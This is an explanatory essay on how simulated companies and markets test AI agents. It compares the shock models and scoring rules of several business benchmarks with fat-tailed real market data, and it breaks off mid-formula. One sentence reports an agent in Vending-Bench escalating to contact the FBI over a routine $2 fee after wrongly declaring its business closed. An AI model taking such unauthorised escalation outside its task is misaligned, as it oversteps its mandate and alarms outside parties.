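# How well simulated companies and markets test AI agents: extreme events, irrational people and the limits of Gaussian noise and regime-switching models

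## How simulated companies and markets are used to test AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly using tools, such as a search engine, a database or an order form. To find out how well agents handle money and long projects, researchers increasingly have them run a simulated company or trade in a simulated market. A program called the simulator works out what customers buy, when deliveries arrive and how much cash is left. One complete pass of an agent through the simulator is a run. A simulator with fixed rules and a score serves as a benchmark that many models can take.

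*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives the agent $500 and a vending machine with a fee of $2 a day. Each task is easy, but keeping at it for months is difficult. Its sequel, *Vending-Bench 2*, from their company Andon Labs, runs for a simulated year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. Other simulators are larger. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives the agent a software company with $1 million to run for 500 days. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnterpriseArena, where the agent is finance chief of a consumer lender for 132 simulated months. In trading benchmarks, the agent buys and sells securities. The same paper compares EnterpriseArena with four trading and investment benchmarks and classes the market in all four as one that does not react to the agent's actions.

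Simulated companies were in use before language models existed. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) includes a version of the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1980s or earlier. Players run a supply chain from factory to retailer and keep over-ordering because the effects of their orders are delayed.

### Why not use a real business?

Business decisions take time to pay off. A shopkeeper pays for stock weeks before selling it, and by the time the money comes in, many other decisions have affected the result. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a cross-border shop using products and prices from real Alibaba.com listings, explains why a live firm is a bad place to first test an agent. The agent's errors waste real money and may mislead real customers. Researchers also can't undo the losses or test a second agent under the same market conditions.

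Company archives show what a firm did, but not what would have happened if it had decided differently. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) make this their main argument for simulation in *MiniCorp*, a simulated e-commerce firm staffed by agents. A researcher can save the state of the simulated market on a given day and replay it with a different decision. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar case for simulating markets in which agents compete for users.

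Simulation is also quick. Most Vending-Bench runs took five to ten hours, and the longest covered 222 simulated days. Real trading yields less data. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start businesses with real money. The ventures displayed there had between zero and four sales each, and all were running at a loss.

### One simulated day, step by step

The loop is much the same everywhere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, describe theirs in unusual detail. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and runs 20 vending machines from one warehouse for 180 days. Each day goes like this:

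1. The simulator delivers any orders that are due (they take three days) and deducts rent for the machines and the warehouse.
2. It sends the agent a report on cash, recent profit, stock and sales. The true demand for each product stays hidden, and so do the sales that a machine missed because a shelf was empty.
3. The agent queries its records, sets prices, orders stock and sends staff to refill machines, at 35 yuan per machine visited. Then it closes the day.
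4. The simulator calculates how attractive each product is, given its price, the stock on the shelf, the weather and the holidays. It then draws a random number of purchase attempts for each machine.
5. It subtracts the goods sold, adds the takings, charges for the visits and moves to the next day.

After day 180 the score is cash plus the unexpired stock at cost price.

Zeng and colleagues write the same loop in one line:

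W(t+1) ~ P( · | W(t), D(t), Z(t) )

W is the state of the simulated world, D the company's decisions and Z the outside events, such as a new tariff. The next state is a random draw from the distribution P, which depends on all three. If an event has no probability under P and is not a possible value of Z, the agent will never face it, however many times the researchers run the simulation.

A number called the random seed fixes the random draws, so that different agents can face the same luck. Chen and colleagues also give each part of their simulator its own stream of random numbers, so that an agent's advertising, for example, cannot change which new customer groups its market research finds. They ran every model three times, always with seed 42. GPT-5.6 Sol ended one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two. Results that vary this much at a single seed show how erratic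 the agent is, but they are very little evidence of how it would do with different luck. Some simulators have no randomness on the market side. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year of online retail, deterministic rules decide what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept.

Scoring rules differ in how soon they end a run when the agent runs out of money. This matters a lot for extreme events, because under a strict rule one sufficiently bad draw can bring the score to zero after years of good management. Vending-Bench 2 stops a run only after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. In EnterpriseArena, a single month with negative cash ends the run with a score of zero, whatever the company was worth the month before.

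### Normal distributions, fat tails and regimes

Suppose a vending machine sells 85, 95, 100, 105 and 115 cans on five days. The mean is 100. The standard deviation measures how far daily sales typically are from the mean. The squares of the five gaps are 225, 25, 0, 25 and 225. Their average is 100, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, which is 10 cans.

The normal, or Gaussian, distribution is the bell-shaped curve that results when many small, independent influences add up. Its mean and standard deviation determine it completely. If the machine's sales follow this curve, about 68% of days fall within one standard deviation of the mean, between 90 and 110 cans, and about 95% fall between 80 and 120. Beyond that, the curve drops extremely fast. A day below 50 cans, five standard deviations under the mean, comes about once in 3.5 million days, or 9,500 years. Gaussian noise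 is a random disturbance drawn from this distribution. Han and colleagues, for example, add such a disturbance to each of their company's operating indicators every month.

The tail of a distribution holds the rare, extreme outcomes, and in a fat tail they are far more likely than under the normal distribution. A common fat-tailed curve, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, can have the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 10. It puts about 96% of days between 80 and 120 cans, so a manager who only checks that range would not notice the difference. But a day below 50 cans comes about every 20 months, and a 180-day run has roughly a one-in-four chance of containing one. A day with no sales, ten standard deviations below the mean, comes about once in 13 years, while under the normal curve the expected wait is far longer than the age of the universe.

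A regime is a state with its own distribution of outcomes. A campus vending machine might sell an average of 100 cans a day in term and 30 in the holidays; an economy has expansions and recessions. A regime-switching model moves at random between regimes, but only those its designer specified. If an expansion has a 5% chance of ending each month, it lasts 20 months on average. Switching between a calm regime and a turbulent one produces more extreme days than a single normal curve with the same overall standard deviation, which is a large part of these models' appeal.

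### Black swans and lesser surprises

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, made the term "black swan" famous. In the *Prologue to The Black Swan* he gives such an event three attributes: it lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to it; its impact is extreme; and people explain it afterwards as if they could have seen it coming. Surprise depends on the observer, so in Taleb's example the slaughter of a turkey is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher.

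People use the term loosely, and it helps to keep apart three things that it tends to cover.

The mildest case is a rare event from a known distribution, such as the 50-can day. Anybody who knows the distribution can compute the odds of such a day, and a researcher only has to run the simulator more times with different seeds to see one.

Other events can be foreseen, but their probability is hard to estimate. A company's most trusted supplier may fail next year, but there is no long record of identical companies from which to estimate how likely that is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. A designer can include such events in a simulation, as Vending-Bench 2 does with suppliers that go out of business, but has to guess how often they happen. An agent's score may depend on that guess.

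Barth and Schreft (2025) reserve the term black swan for events that nobody has thought of, or "unknown unknowns". Their paper, *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, argues that no policy can prevent new ones, and that regulators should therefore build a financial system able to withstand crises they cannot foresee. A designer cannot put an event on a simulator's list without having thought of it, so whether a simulator can contain a black swan depends on whether the event must be unforeseen by the designer or only by the agent.

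### Irrational people and erratic people

The other source of trouble is irrational behaviour by customers, investors and suppliers, meaning a systematic departure from consistent, self-interested choice. In herding, people copy others and disregard what they know themselves. In a panic, they sell or withdraw at almost any price. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. A loss-averse person will repeatedly turn down an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10, although a long series of such bets would almost certainly make money.

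Erratic behaviour has no consistent direction, so it largely cancels out across many independent customers. If 10,000 customers each toss a coin to decide whether to buy, total sales average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, or 1% of the average. If they copy one another instead, sales can land anywhere between zero and 10,000. Herding can create a fat tail even when each person's behaviour looks unremarkable, and a simulator that only adds independent noise to each customer's choice will miss it.

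A bank run can be a disaster for depositors as a group even when each of them is acting sensibly, because a depositor who expects everyone else to empty the bank does well to get there first. An agent running the bank needs to have encountered customers who all leave at once, whether or not they are being rational. Many simulated customers are much more predictable. In CEO-Bench, each customer has a hidden minimum quality for every price and subscribes if the product exceeds it.

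### Fidelity and validity

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the part of the world it represents. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The two often go together, but validity also depends on how strong the conclusion is, so a crude simulator can be enough for a modest conclusion, while a bold one may need more support than even a detailed simulator can give.

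Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson) tests whether agents stay coherent over long periods, and its crude simulation of demand hardly matters for that purpose. The language model GPT-4o made up each product's usual price, base sales and price sensitivity, and a formula adjusts these for the weekday, month and weather before adding random noise. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed for reasons unrelated to demand. It acted as if a delivery had arrived when it had not, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when its account was still charged the $2 fee.

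AutoVend is much better validated against real data. Shi and colleagues based it on six months of sales records from 99 real vending machines. They tested their demand model by fitting it to earlier data and comparing its predictions with eight later weeks of sales at 67 machines. Predicted total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure. Weekly predictions for individual machines were off by 47% on average, weighted by volume, compared with 56% for carrying forward each machine's previous four weeks. However, this comparison covered only standard prices and neutral weather. The researchers chose how strongly customers respond to price changes, and they say this setting remains unvalidated. AutoVend therefore provides decent evidence about an agent's stocking decisions but much weaker evidence about its pricing, and the agent's final score combines the two.

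Papers differ on how realistic a simulation needs to be. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) holds that a simulated organisation need not reconstruct a real one, as long as it behaves in meaningful ways. Zeng and colleagues, who want to train agents on their simulator as well as test them, also require the market's response to a decision to have the right direction, timing, winners and losers, and trade-offs. Otherwise, agents learn quirks of the program that do not carry over to real markets, a problem they call simulator overfitting. Pan and colleagues address the same problem by checking the scoring. They compare using each mechanism as intended with neglecting or misusing it, to check that good business practice is what earns the money. This is a useful test of whether the score rewards skill inside the simulation, but it cannot show whether the simulation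 lacks something that real firms face.

Han and colleagues warn against taking a high score on their benchmark to mean that an agent is ready to manage real money. They concede that Gaussian noise and regime changes may not fully capture black swans and human irrationality. Their warning also applies to other benchmarks. If a simulator leaves out the worst events and the most irrational behaviour, its scores might still rank agents correctly for ordinary conditions, or they might favour the agents that would be ruined first in a crisis. Which is closer to the truth depends on what the simulators contain, how real markets and people differ from them, and how agents behave when they meet those differences.

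## What random events the published benchmarks contain

A simulator's rules determine how bad a month can get for a simulated company, and most designers publish those rules as formulas in an appendix. Han and colleagues publish nearly all of EnterpriseArena's constants, so a reader can calculate the odds of a bad month without running an agent.

### A lender whose borrowers keep paying

The lender in EnterpriseArena starts with $15 million in cash, no debt and 5,000 borrowers, whose loans average $10,000. Each month the agent may look things up with its tools. It must then either ask for new funding, close the books (bring the company's accounts up to date) or pass.

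Four indicators of the company's performance receive a random disturbance every month. For three of them the rule is:

x′ = x + e, with e ~ N(0, s²)

Here x is the indicator before the disturbance, and N(0, s²) is the normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The value of s is 2.0 percentage points for gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs), 1.5 for the EBITDA margin (which also deducts operating costs but not interest, tax or depreciation) and 0.5 for the growth rate of the customer base. Each indicator has its own draw, and the rules don't link the draws. The simulator then clips gross margin to between 10% and 80% and the EBITDA margin to between 0% and 60%.

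The formula doesn't specify whether x is last month's value or a benchmark for the current month. If x is last month's value, the disturbances accumulate, and after 132 months the standard deviation of gross margin would be 2.0 × √132, or about 23 points, before clipping. If x is a benchmark, the disturbances don't carry over from one month to the next. The second reading seems more likely, because Han and colleagues collected monthly industry figures for exactly these three indicators. On either reading, single-month disturbances are mild. The worst one in a full run typically lowers gross margin by about five points, and a ten-point drop, at five standard deviations, will practically never happen.

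The fourth indicator is the collection rate, the share of the money due that the lender receives. Each month, the simulator starts from 97%, adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, and clips the result to between 85% and 100%. About one full-length run in six contains a month at the 85% minimum. Because the next month starts again from 97%, collections average less than 90% in only about one half-year in 100,000.

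The collection formula includes neither unemployment nor interest rates. This is a serious gap for a consumer lender, because in a real recession many borrowers lose their income at the same time and stay behind on their payments for months.

Trouble is more likely to come from fundraising. When the agent tries to sell shares, its chance of success is

p × 0.75ⁿ

where p depends on the mood of the stock market and n is the number of share sales that have already succeeded. If p were 0.8, the first sale would have an 80% chance, the second 60% and the third 45%. For loans, the simulator multiplies a similar market factor by a penalty for existing debt. The penalty begins when debt reaches half of equity, and at about 1.17 times equity nobody will lend at all. A successful request brings in between 70% and 100% of the amount requested, and the money arrives after one to six months, with each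 delay equally likely. An agent that waits until its cash is nearly gone will therefore often go bankrupt with the funding already agreed.

In a given market state, each attempt to raise money succeeds or fails independently of the others, so a company with a 45% chance per attempt fails six times in a row only about 3% of the time. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their rules leave out "multi-year funding droughts or total market freezes", the events most dangerous to a company that depends on outside funding.

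### The same eleven years in every run

Han and colleagues give two inconsistent descriptions of the outside economy. In the text of their appendix, economic and industry indicators follow "regime-dependent transition models" calibrated on historical data, with phases of expansion, neutral conditions and recession. Such a model would give each run its own sequence of good and bad years. But their table of rules labels the economic and stock market indicators deterministic and fixes them to the monthly record from January 2015 to December 2025.

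The table is more specific than the text, and other details agree with it. The path is exactly 132 months long, the length of a run. In the log of one failed run, the two-year US Treasury yield in the opening month is 0.55%, which fits the very low interest rates of early 2015. So EnterpriseArena very probably replays a single stretch of history and randomizes only the company's own indicators and its fundraising in each run. The warning that black swans may escape "regime-dependent transitions" refers to a mechanism that is not in the table.

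One clear advantage of a fixed path is that every agent faces the same economy. But every run then contains the same large outside events, so adding runs doesn't add new events. A developer who has watched a few runs knows when the bad months will come in all the others.

Most agents that go bankrupt do so between months 40 and 60, when, according to Han and colleagues, outside conditions turn from favourable to adverse. If month 0 is January 2015, this window runs from May 2018 to January 2020, and the pandemic reached the US economy in month 62, March 2020. Most of the failed agents would then have gone bankrupt before the one extreme event on the path, during an American expansion, although one with rising interest rates and a sharp fall in share prices at the end of 2018. This is an inference from the dates, since Han and colleagues do not match failures to calendar months.

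Some of these failures may have had little to do with the economy. GPT-5.4 passed in 99% of its actions. In the run that Han and colleagues describe, its cash rose to $40.3 million by month 24 as borrowers repaid old loans, fell to $1.9 million by month 34, recovered to about $15 million and ran out in month 59. The agent had stopped checking its balance, and in month 57 it was still citing $10.66 million when the true figure was $6.3 million. An agent this inattentive would probably have failed in calmer years too.

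The agents that lasted past month 62 faced a mild form of the pandemic. Volatility and interest rates moved as they did in 2020, which changed the odds of getting new funding and its price. But the collection rate for April 2020 was drawn from the same distribution, centered around 97%, as in any other month.

### Who survived EnterpriseArena

Han and colleagues tested eleven models and report that 16% of runs survived all 132 months. The rates for individual models vary a lot:

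| Model | Runs that survived |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama-3-8B | 20% each |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B, Mixtral-8x7B | 0% |

These eleven survival rates average 19%, not 16%, probably because the 16% leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 50% rate is impossible with the stated five runs, and the spread of its scores fits two runs, one of which survived. Of the other 50 runs, eight survived, which is exactly 16%. The results table also gives an average of 26%, which matches the figures only if it includes the human players.

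The two human players were finance professionals, one with more than eight years of experience and the other with more than 14. Both survived, with an average score of $152.2 million, against $78.8 million for Qwen3.5-9B, the best model. They knew that no real money was at stake. Han and colleagues call the simulator's operating rules "expert-validated". In their profiles of the two players, they neither mention validation work nor rule it out. If the players had helped to check the rules, they would have had a large advantage over the models.

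The humans built up more than $150 million in cash during the first 20 months. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that they anticipated the downturn. The scoring formula suggests a simpler reason:

score = 5 × revenue of the last twelve months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

The formula does not subtract debt or divide the company's value by the number of shares. An agent that sells $50 million of new shares and leaves the money in the bank raises its score by $50 million, even though the old shareholders are no richer. The humans raised $207.1 million on average and finished with $136.7 million in cash, about 90% of their score. A large cash reserve protects against bad months, but it would also raise the score in a world without them, so a high score is weak evidence of foresight.

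### A competitor that catches up

CEO-Bench, the simulated software company, has a richer set of random events. Chen and colleagues use at least five kinds of distribution:

- A normal distribution sets how much a research project improves the product.
- A Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent arrivals, sets the number of new prospective customers each day. If the expected number is 2,500, the standard deviation is 50, or 2%.
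- A Bernoulli draw, which is a weighted coin toss, decides whether a customer cancels for reasons beyond the company's control, such as a budget cut.
- A uniform distribution, in which all values within a range are equally likely, adds noise to the damage that a cancellation does to the company's reputation.
- A log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, sets the size of a competitor's product improvement.

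The last of these could produce very large shocks, but the simulator caps them. It then scales up the capped values as the run goes on, so rivals become more dangerous over time.

The economy follows an index modelled on the purchasing managers' index, a monthly business survey. Every day the index moves part of the way towards a target, and normally distributed noise is added. The target rises and falls in a smooth wave, so recessions arrive gradually and at regular intervals. The index can't leave a fixed range. It affects how many prospects appear, what customers will pay and how fast business clients sign contracts. The agent sees only averages that the simulator publishes after a delay, so it may notice a downturn late.

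There are also temporary surges in demand, each of which multiplies the flow of prospects. Overlapping surges multiply each other, so two that each double the flow would together quadruple it. Chen and colleagues intend the surges to represent good news, such as press attention. But a surge can hurt a company that is short of server capacity, because overload makes outages more likely and lowers quality for every customer.

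The competitor is the most interesting source of trouble because it reacts to the agent. Once a minimum interval has passed since its last move, it has a fixed chance of moving each day. A move raises the quality that all customers expect, either by the random amount described above or by 20% to 50% of the agent's recent gains, whichever is larger. An agent with a large general lead can thus lose up to half of it in one day. The largest possible shock grows with the company's success, which Gaussian noise of a fixed size cannot reproduce. Improvements aimed at particular customer groups are harder for the competitor to copy. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the task became much easier.

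Each customer decides by formula, as in the subscription rule already described. Some of the later steps give dissatisfaction more weight than satisfaction, which Chen and colleagues justify with research on loss aversion, a well-known human bias. Customers also affect one another through reputation, since unhappy customers reduce the number of new ones in their own group and in related groups. But no customer cancels because others are cancelling, so the simulation has no equivalent of a bank run.

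Many customers can still leave at once. When the competitor moves, every customer's minimum acceptable quality rises at the same time, and those who were barely satisfied no longer are. On day 231 of its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 analysed recent renewals and found a group of 10,613 subscribers who had all cancelled. This is a severe shock for any company, and it came from consistent customers following fixed rules. The simulator has no mass departures unrelated to the product, such as one set off by a false rumour. It also leaves out security breaches, legal compliance and fundraising, where real software companies run into sudden trouble.

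The paper gives most of the other constants in its formulas only as symbols. These include the limits on the competitor's random improvements and on the economic index, so a reader can tell that these shocks have a maximum but can't calculate it.

### A fixed rule beats every model

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each, and the company went bankrupt in 25 of the 48 runs. Only three models had a best run that ended with more than the starting $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million.

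A simple program that uses no language model did better than all of them, with $15.8 million. It keeps prices fixed and focuses on one customer group, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and $750 a day on advertising. It adjusts server capacity to recent use and stops optional spending if cash drops to $100,000. Apart from these two adjustments, it does not respond to the economy, the competitor or the demand surges.

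The comparison favors the program in two ways. Chen and colleagues picked the best of 24 versions using the same random seed that they used to test the models, so its settings suit that particular sequence of events. The program also uses the best advertising channel for its customer group according to the simulator's internal table, which the agents have to infer from sales data. Still, a company can grow almost sixteenfold with this seed while hardly responding to changing conditions, so a model could score well without being good at handling shocks.

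The models' scores have also changed a great deal between versions of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*, the best earlier results were $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5, $27.8 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. All three beat the fixed program then, but none does in the newer results, where GPT-5.5's best completed run ends with $33,260.

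The program's score is $15.76 million in both versions, so the change probably came from how the models were run rather than from the simulated market, unless the researchers carried the old figure over. The software through which a model acts clearly affects its results. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 through Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, two tools built mainly for programming, both models acted less often and earned less than with the researchers' own minimal software.

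### Bad suppliers, unknown odds

In Vending-Bench 2, most of the trouble comes from other businesses. Andon Labs added four problems that the original Vending-Bench lacked, after running real vending machines:

- Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, with absurd prices or by changing the terms after making an attractive offer.
- Honest suppliers also bargain hard.
- Deliveries may be late, and a supplier that has been reliable can go out of business.
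- Dissatisfied customers may demand expensive refunds at any time.

This list has better support than most because it draws on experience with real machines, but Andon Labs does not say how often these events occur or how much they cost. The agent seems to risk little more than the money tied up in an order, since the machine's fee is only $730 a year and the published rules don't mention loans.

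Language models play the suppliers, who negotiate by email. This allows deceit that designers don't have to script in detail, and could produce behaviour they didn't expect. But the simulated suppliers may be gullible. Chen and colleagues criticise the Vending-Bench family for this, saying that a supplier can reward an agent for promises no real business would believe.

In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, 31 times the starting $500. Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs attributes the best results to steady work throughout the year and to finding products at good prices. It publishes no comparison runs without supplier failures or delivery delays, so outsiders can't tell how much these problems affect the scores.

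A variant called Vending-Bench Arena places several agents' machines at the same location. The agents start price wars and may also trade or cooperate. These surprises come from the other agents' decisions, so their size is not drawn from a preset distribution.

### Surprises with advance notice

Business Arena, the cross-border shop, uses more real data than the other three. Pan and colleagues took 965 offers for 135 products from 831 suppliers on Alibaba.com. Ordinary tariffs come from World Bank data, and seasonal demand comes from retail statistics for the United States, Europe and China. A run lasts 30 simulated days, which represent a calendar year of festivals and shopping seasons.

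During a run, demand and suppliers' costs may shift, shipping may be disrupted and new legal requirements may come in. Tariffs may also change suddenly, by amounts the researchers calibrated on the trade conflict between the United States and China. A product's purchase price is its original cost multiplied by a factor that reflects the season, the economy, suppliers' capacity and current disruptions.

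The simulator gives the agent hints before market events. Some hints are false, but Pan and colleagues made sure that a careful agent can find enough public evidence to tell which are true. This is a sensible way to test judgement, but it makes the events nearly the opposite of Taleb's black swans, which nothing in the past convincingly points to.

The simulator also guarantees that an agent can raise cash in a crisis. The agent can sell unsold stock at any time for 85% of its cost, however many other sellers are in difficulty. It can sell customers' unpaid invoices at a discount of 5% to 18%, and at the end of the run it recovers 97% of whatever customers still owe. In one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in goods. It sold off slow-moving stock, stopped advertising, corrected its prices and kept the business going. The recovery shows good judgement, but it also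 depended on a guaranteed buyer, whereas real crises are hardest on companies that have to sell when everybody else is selling too.

The agent competes with sixty scripted sellers of ten types, such as a discounter who aims for 95% of the typical competitor's price and a premium seller who charges three times cost. Each seller follows a fixed daily routine, so they can't panic, and they can copy one another's mistakes only where they are scripted to track prices. The paper describes the sellers in detail but does not give the rule buyers use to choose among them.

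The 15 models' average final wealth ranged about ninefold, from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run started with $80,000, and 51% of the 150 runs lost money. The best strategy that the researchers wrote by hand earned $436,195. Unlike the fixed program in CEO-Bench, it used only information that the agents could also see.

Agents caused some of their heaviest losses themselves. The fine for selling without a required permit is at least $500 for the first violation, rising to at least $2,500 from the fifth on. MiniMax M2.5 paid an average of $51,750 in fines per run, almost two thirds of its starting capital. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified that it lacked a certificate but never applied for one, and paid $80,000.

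Pan and colleagues also measured how much the unexpected events matter, which hardly any other benchmark designers do. They ran hand-written strategies that differed in only one respect, using ten seeds. A strategy that responded to incidents affecting products, suppliers or shipping routes ended with $106,693 on average. One that ignored them ended with $103,106, only about 3% less. Chasing misleading signals was much worse, at $74,264. Changes in demand mattered more. A strategy that checked the evidence and then bought into real opportunities made $115,791, while one that ignored these changes made $91,883.

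The disruptions in Business Arena therefore have a small effect compared with the rest of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's final wealth had a standard deviation of $47,185 across ten runs of the same simulated world, 13 times the average cost of ignoring incidents. Pricing also had a far larger effect than disruptions. A strategy finished with $35,697 when it sold close to cost and $144,069 when it used disciplined pricing. An agent that handled disruptions very badly could still finish near the top of the ranking.

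### The four sets of rules compared

Three of the benchmarks give every model the same large outside events. EnterpriseArena replays one history, while CEO-Bench and the main ranking of Business Arena each use one random seed. Pan and colleagues point out that their ranking holds only for the world they tested, and that testing other worlds would require other seeds. Andon Labs do not say whether their five runs share a seed. More runs would help but are expensive. The best CEO-Bench run of Claude Opus 4.8 cost $348 in model fees.

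| Benchmark | Source of shocks | Largest possible shock | Who plays the people | Runs in the main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EnterpriseArena | Monthly Gaussian noise, luck in fundraising and the economic record of 2015–2025 | Collections fall to 85% for a month; funding conditions get as bad as in the historical record | Formulas for investors and lenders; borrowers appear only as a collection rate | Five per model, apparently two for Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus two human players |
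| CEO-Bench | Random draws, a smooth economic cycle, demand surges and a competitor that reacts | The competitor wipes out up to half of a general quality lead; limits on the other shocks are not printed | Individual customers who follow formulas | Three per model, all with seed 42 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Dishonest or failing suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands | Not published | Language models as suppliers; customer demand depends on price, season and weather | Five per model |
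| Business Arena | Tariff changes, shifts in demand and costs, shipping disruptions and new legal requirements | Sizes not printed; unsold stock always fetches 85% of its cost | Sixty scripted sellers; the buyers' rule is not given | Ten per model, all in one simulated world |

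## How market and company data differ from Gaussian noise

In EnterpriseArena, a ten-point drop in gross margin within one month is a five-standard-deviation event, so Gaussian noise almost never produces one. Whether this is a serious flaw depends on how often real companies have such months. By far the most evidence about extreme changes comes from share prices, because exchanges record every trade. Companies publish their sales and costs a few times a year at most, so there is less evidence about them, but both kinds of data contain far more extreme outcomes than the normal distribution allows.

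### From cotton prices to the cubic law

Market researchers mostly study returns, which are changes in the logarithm of a price over some period. For small changes, a return is almost the same as the percentage change. In 1900 Louis Bachelier modelled price changes as independent draws from a normal distribution. The usual justification is that a day's change is the sum of many small reactions to news.

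In the 1960s Benoit Mandelbrot found that cotton prices jumped much too often for this model. He described their tail with a power law:

P(|r| > x) ∝ x^−α

The left side is the probability that a return r, up or down, is larger than x. The tail exponent α determines how quickly large returns become rare, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Mandelbrot estimated α at about 1.7 for cotton, and according to *On the nature of the stock market* this estimate fitted daily and monthly prices equally well. When the exponent is below 2, the variance is infinite, so the standard deviation of a sample never settles, however much data one collects. *The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* (Inoua, 2015) recounts that Eugene Fama, Mandelbrot's doctoral student, soon reported exponents below 2 for 30 Dow Jones stocks as well.

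Mandelbrot had only about 2,000 data points. *Scaling of the distribution of fluctuations of financial market indices* (Gopikrishnan, Plerou and colleagues) used about 1.2 million one-minute returns from 1984 to 1996 for the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. For returns between 3 and 50 standard deviations in size, the exponent was 3.05 for rises and 2.94 for falls. Daily returns in Tokyo and Hong Kong gave almost the same values. *Scaling of the distribution of price fluctuations of individual companies* (Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues) used 40 million five-minute returns from the shares of 1,000 US companies and found exponents of 3.10 for rises and 2.84 for falls. An exponent above 2 implies a finite variance, so Mandelbrot was right about the fat tail but probably wrong about the infinite variance.

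With a power-law exponent of 3, a return twice as large is eight times as rare. Under the normal distribution, a fall of ten standard deviations is about 38 quadrillion times as rare as a fall of five.

Physicists named this pattern the inverse cubic law. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) describes estimates of the exponent from other markets as consistently close to 3. But in their review *Financial Return Distributions* (2021), Watorek, Kwapień and Drożdż report that some assets have other exponents, and that for some a curve that falls faster than a power law fits better. They therefore treat the cubic law as a useful reference rather than a universal law. The only result they find in every study they review is that returns have heavy tails, at least over short periods.

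### Cont's eleven stylised facts

Fat tails are one of eleven patterns, known as stylised facts, that *Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) collected from earlier studies of many markets. Modellers now often judge a simulated market by how many of these patterns it reproduces. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) tested all eleven on the same data, the trades in the 30 Dow Jones stocks from October 2018 to March 2019.

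| Stylised fact | Meaning | Clear support in the Dow 30? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No linear autocorrelation | Beyond about 20 minutes, past returns hardly predict whether the next is up or down | Yes |
| Heavy tails | Extreme returns are much more common than under the normal distribution | Yes |
| Gain/loss asymmetry | Prices have large falls but no equally large rises | No |
| Aggregational Gaussianity | Returns over longer periods look more normal | Yes |
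| Intermittency | Large moves come in irregular bursts | Yes |
| Volatility clustering | Large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction | Yes |
| Conditional heavy tails | Correcting for clustering leaves the tails thinner but still heavy | Yes |
| Slow decay | The size of one move stays related to the size of much later ones | Yes |
| Leverage effect | Volatility rises when prices fall | No |
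| Volume and volatility | Trading is heavier when prices move more | Yes |
| Asymmetry in timescales | Volatility over long intervals predicts volatility over short ones better than the reverse | No |

Independent Gaussian noise has the first property but lacks the heavy tails, the bursts and the clustering.

Five months of single-stock data are a weak basis for dismissing the asymmetry between gains and losses. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (2025) covers a much longer period and reports a heavier tail for losses than for gains across market types and time scales. An index can also fall more sharply than it rises because its stocks tend to fall together, and testing one stock at a time would miss this effect.

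Ratliff-Crain and colleagues also divided each return by that day's standard deviation and by the usual volatility at that time of day. For intervals of 20 minutes or more, this removed nearly all the excess over the normal curve. Much of the fat tail therefore seems to come from the difference between calm and turbulent days, which is a good argument for a mixture of normal distributions. But a day's standard deviation is known only after the day ends, and a single huge move raises it, making that move look less extreme than it was.

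### 19 October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. Its daily returns have a standard deviation of about 1%, so this was a fall of 20 to 25 standard deviations, depending on the years used to calculate the standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, a fall of at least 20 standard deviations has a probability of about 3 in 10^89 on any given day. Under a Student's t distribution with the same standard deviation and three degrees of freedom, which give it a tail exponent of 3, a fall that large is expected about once in 150 years.

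One crash can't show that this curve is correct, but it does show that the normal curve is useless this far from the mean. Inoua also counts the crash among the extreme moves that happened without special economic news, so a simulator whose shocks all come from outside events might not produce such a crash, even if those shocks had a fat tail.

### Sales growth and project costs

Share prices reflect the expectations of investors, and a company's sales could be much steadier. In *Scaling Behaviour in the Growth of Companies* (1996), Stanley and colleagues examined yearly sales growth at publicly traded US manufacturers from 1975 to 1991. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the normal distribution is an upside-down parabola. Their data formed a tent, with a sharp peak and straight sides. This is the Laplace distribution:

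p(g) = exp(−√2 |g − m| / s) / (√2 s)

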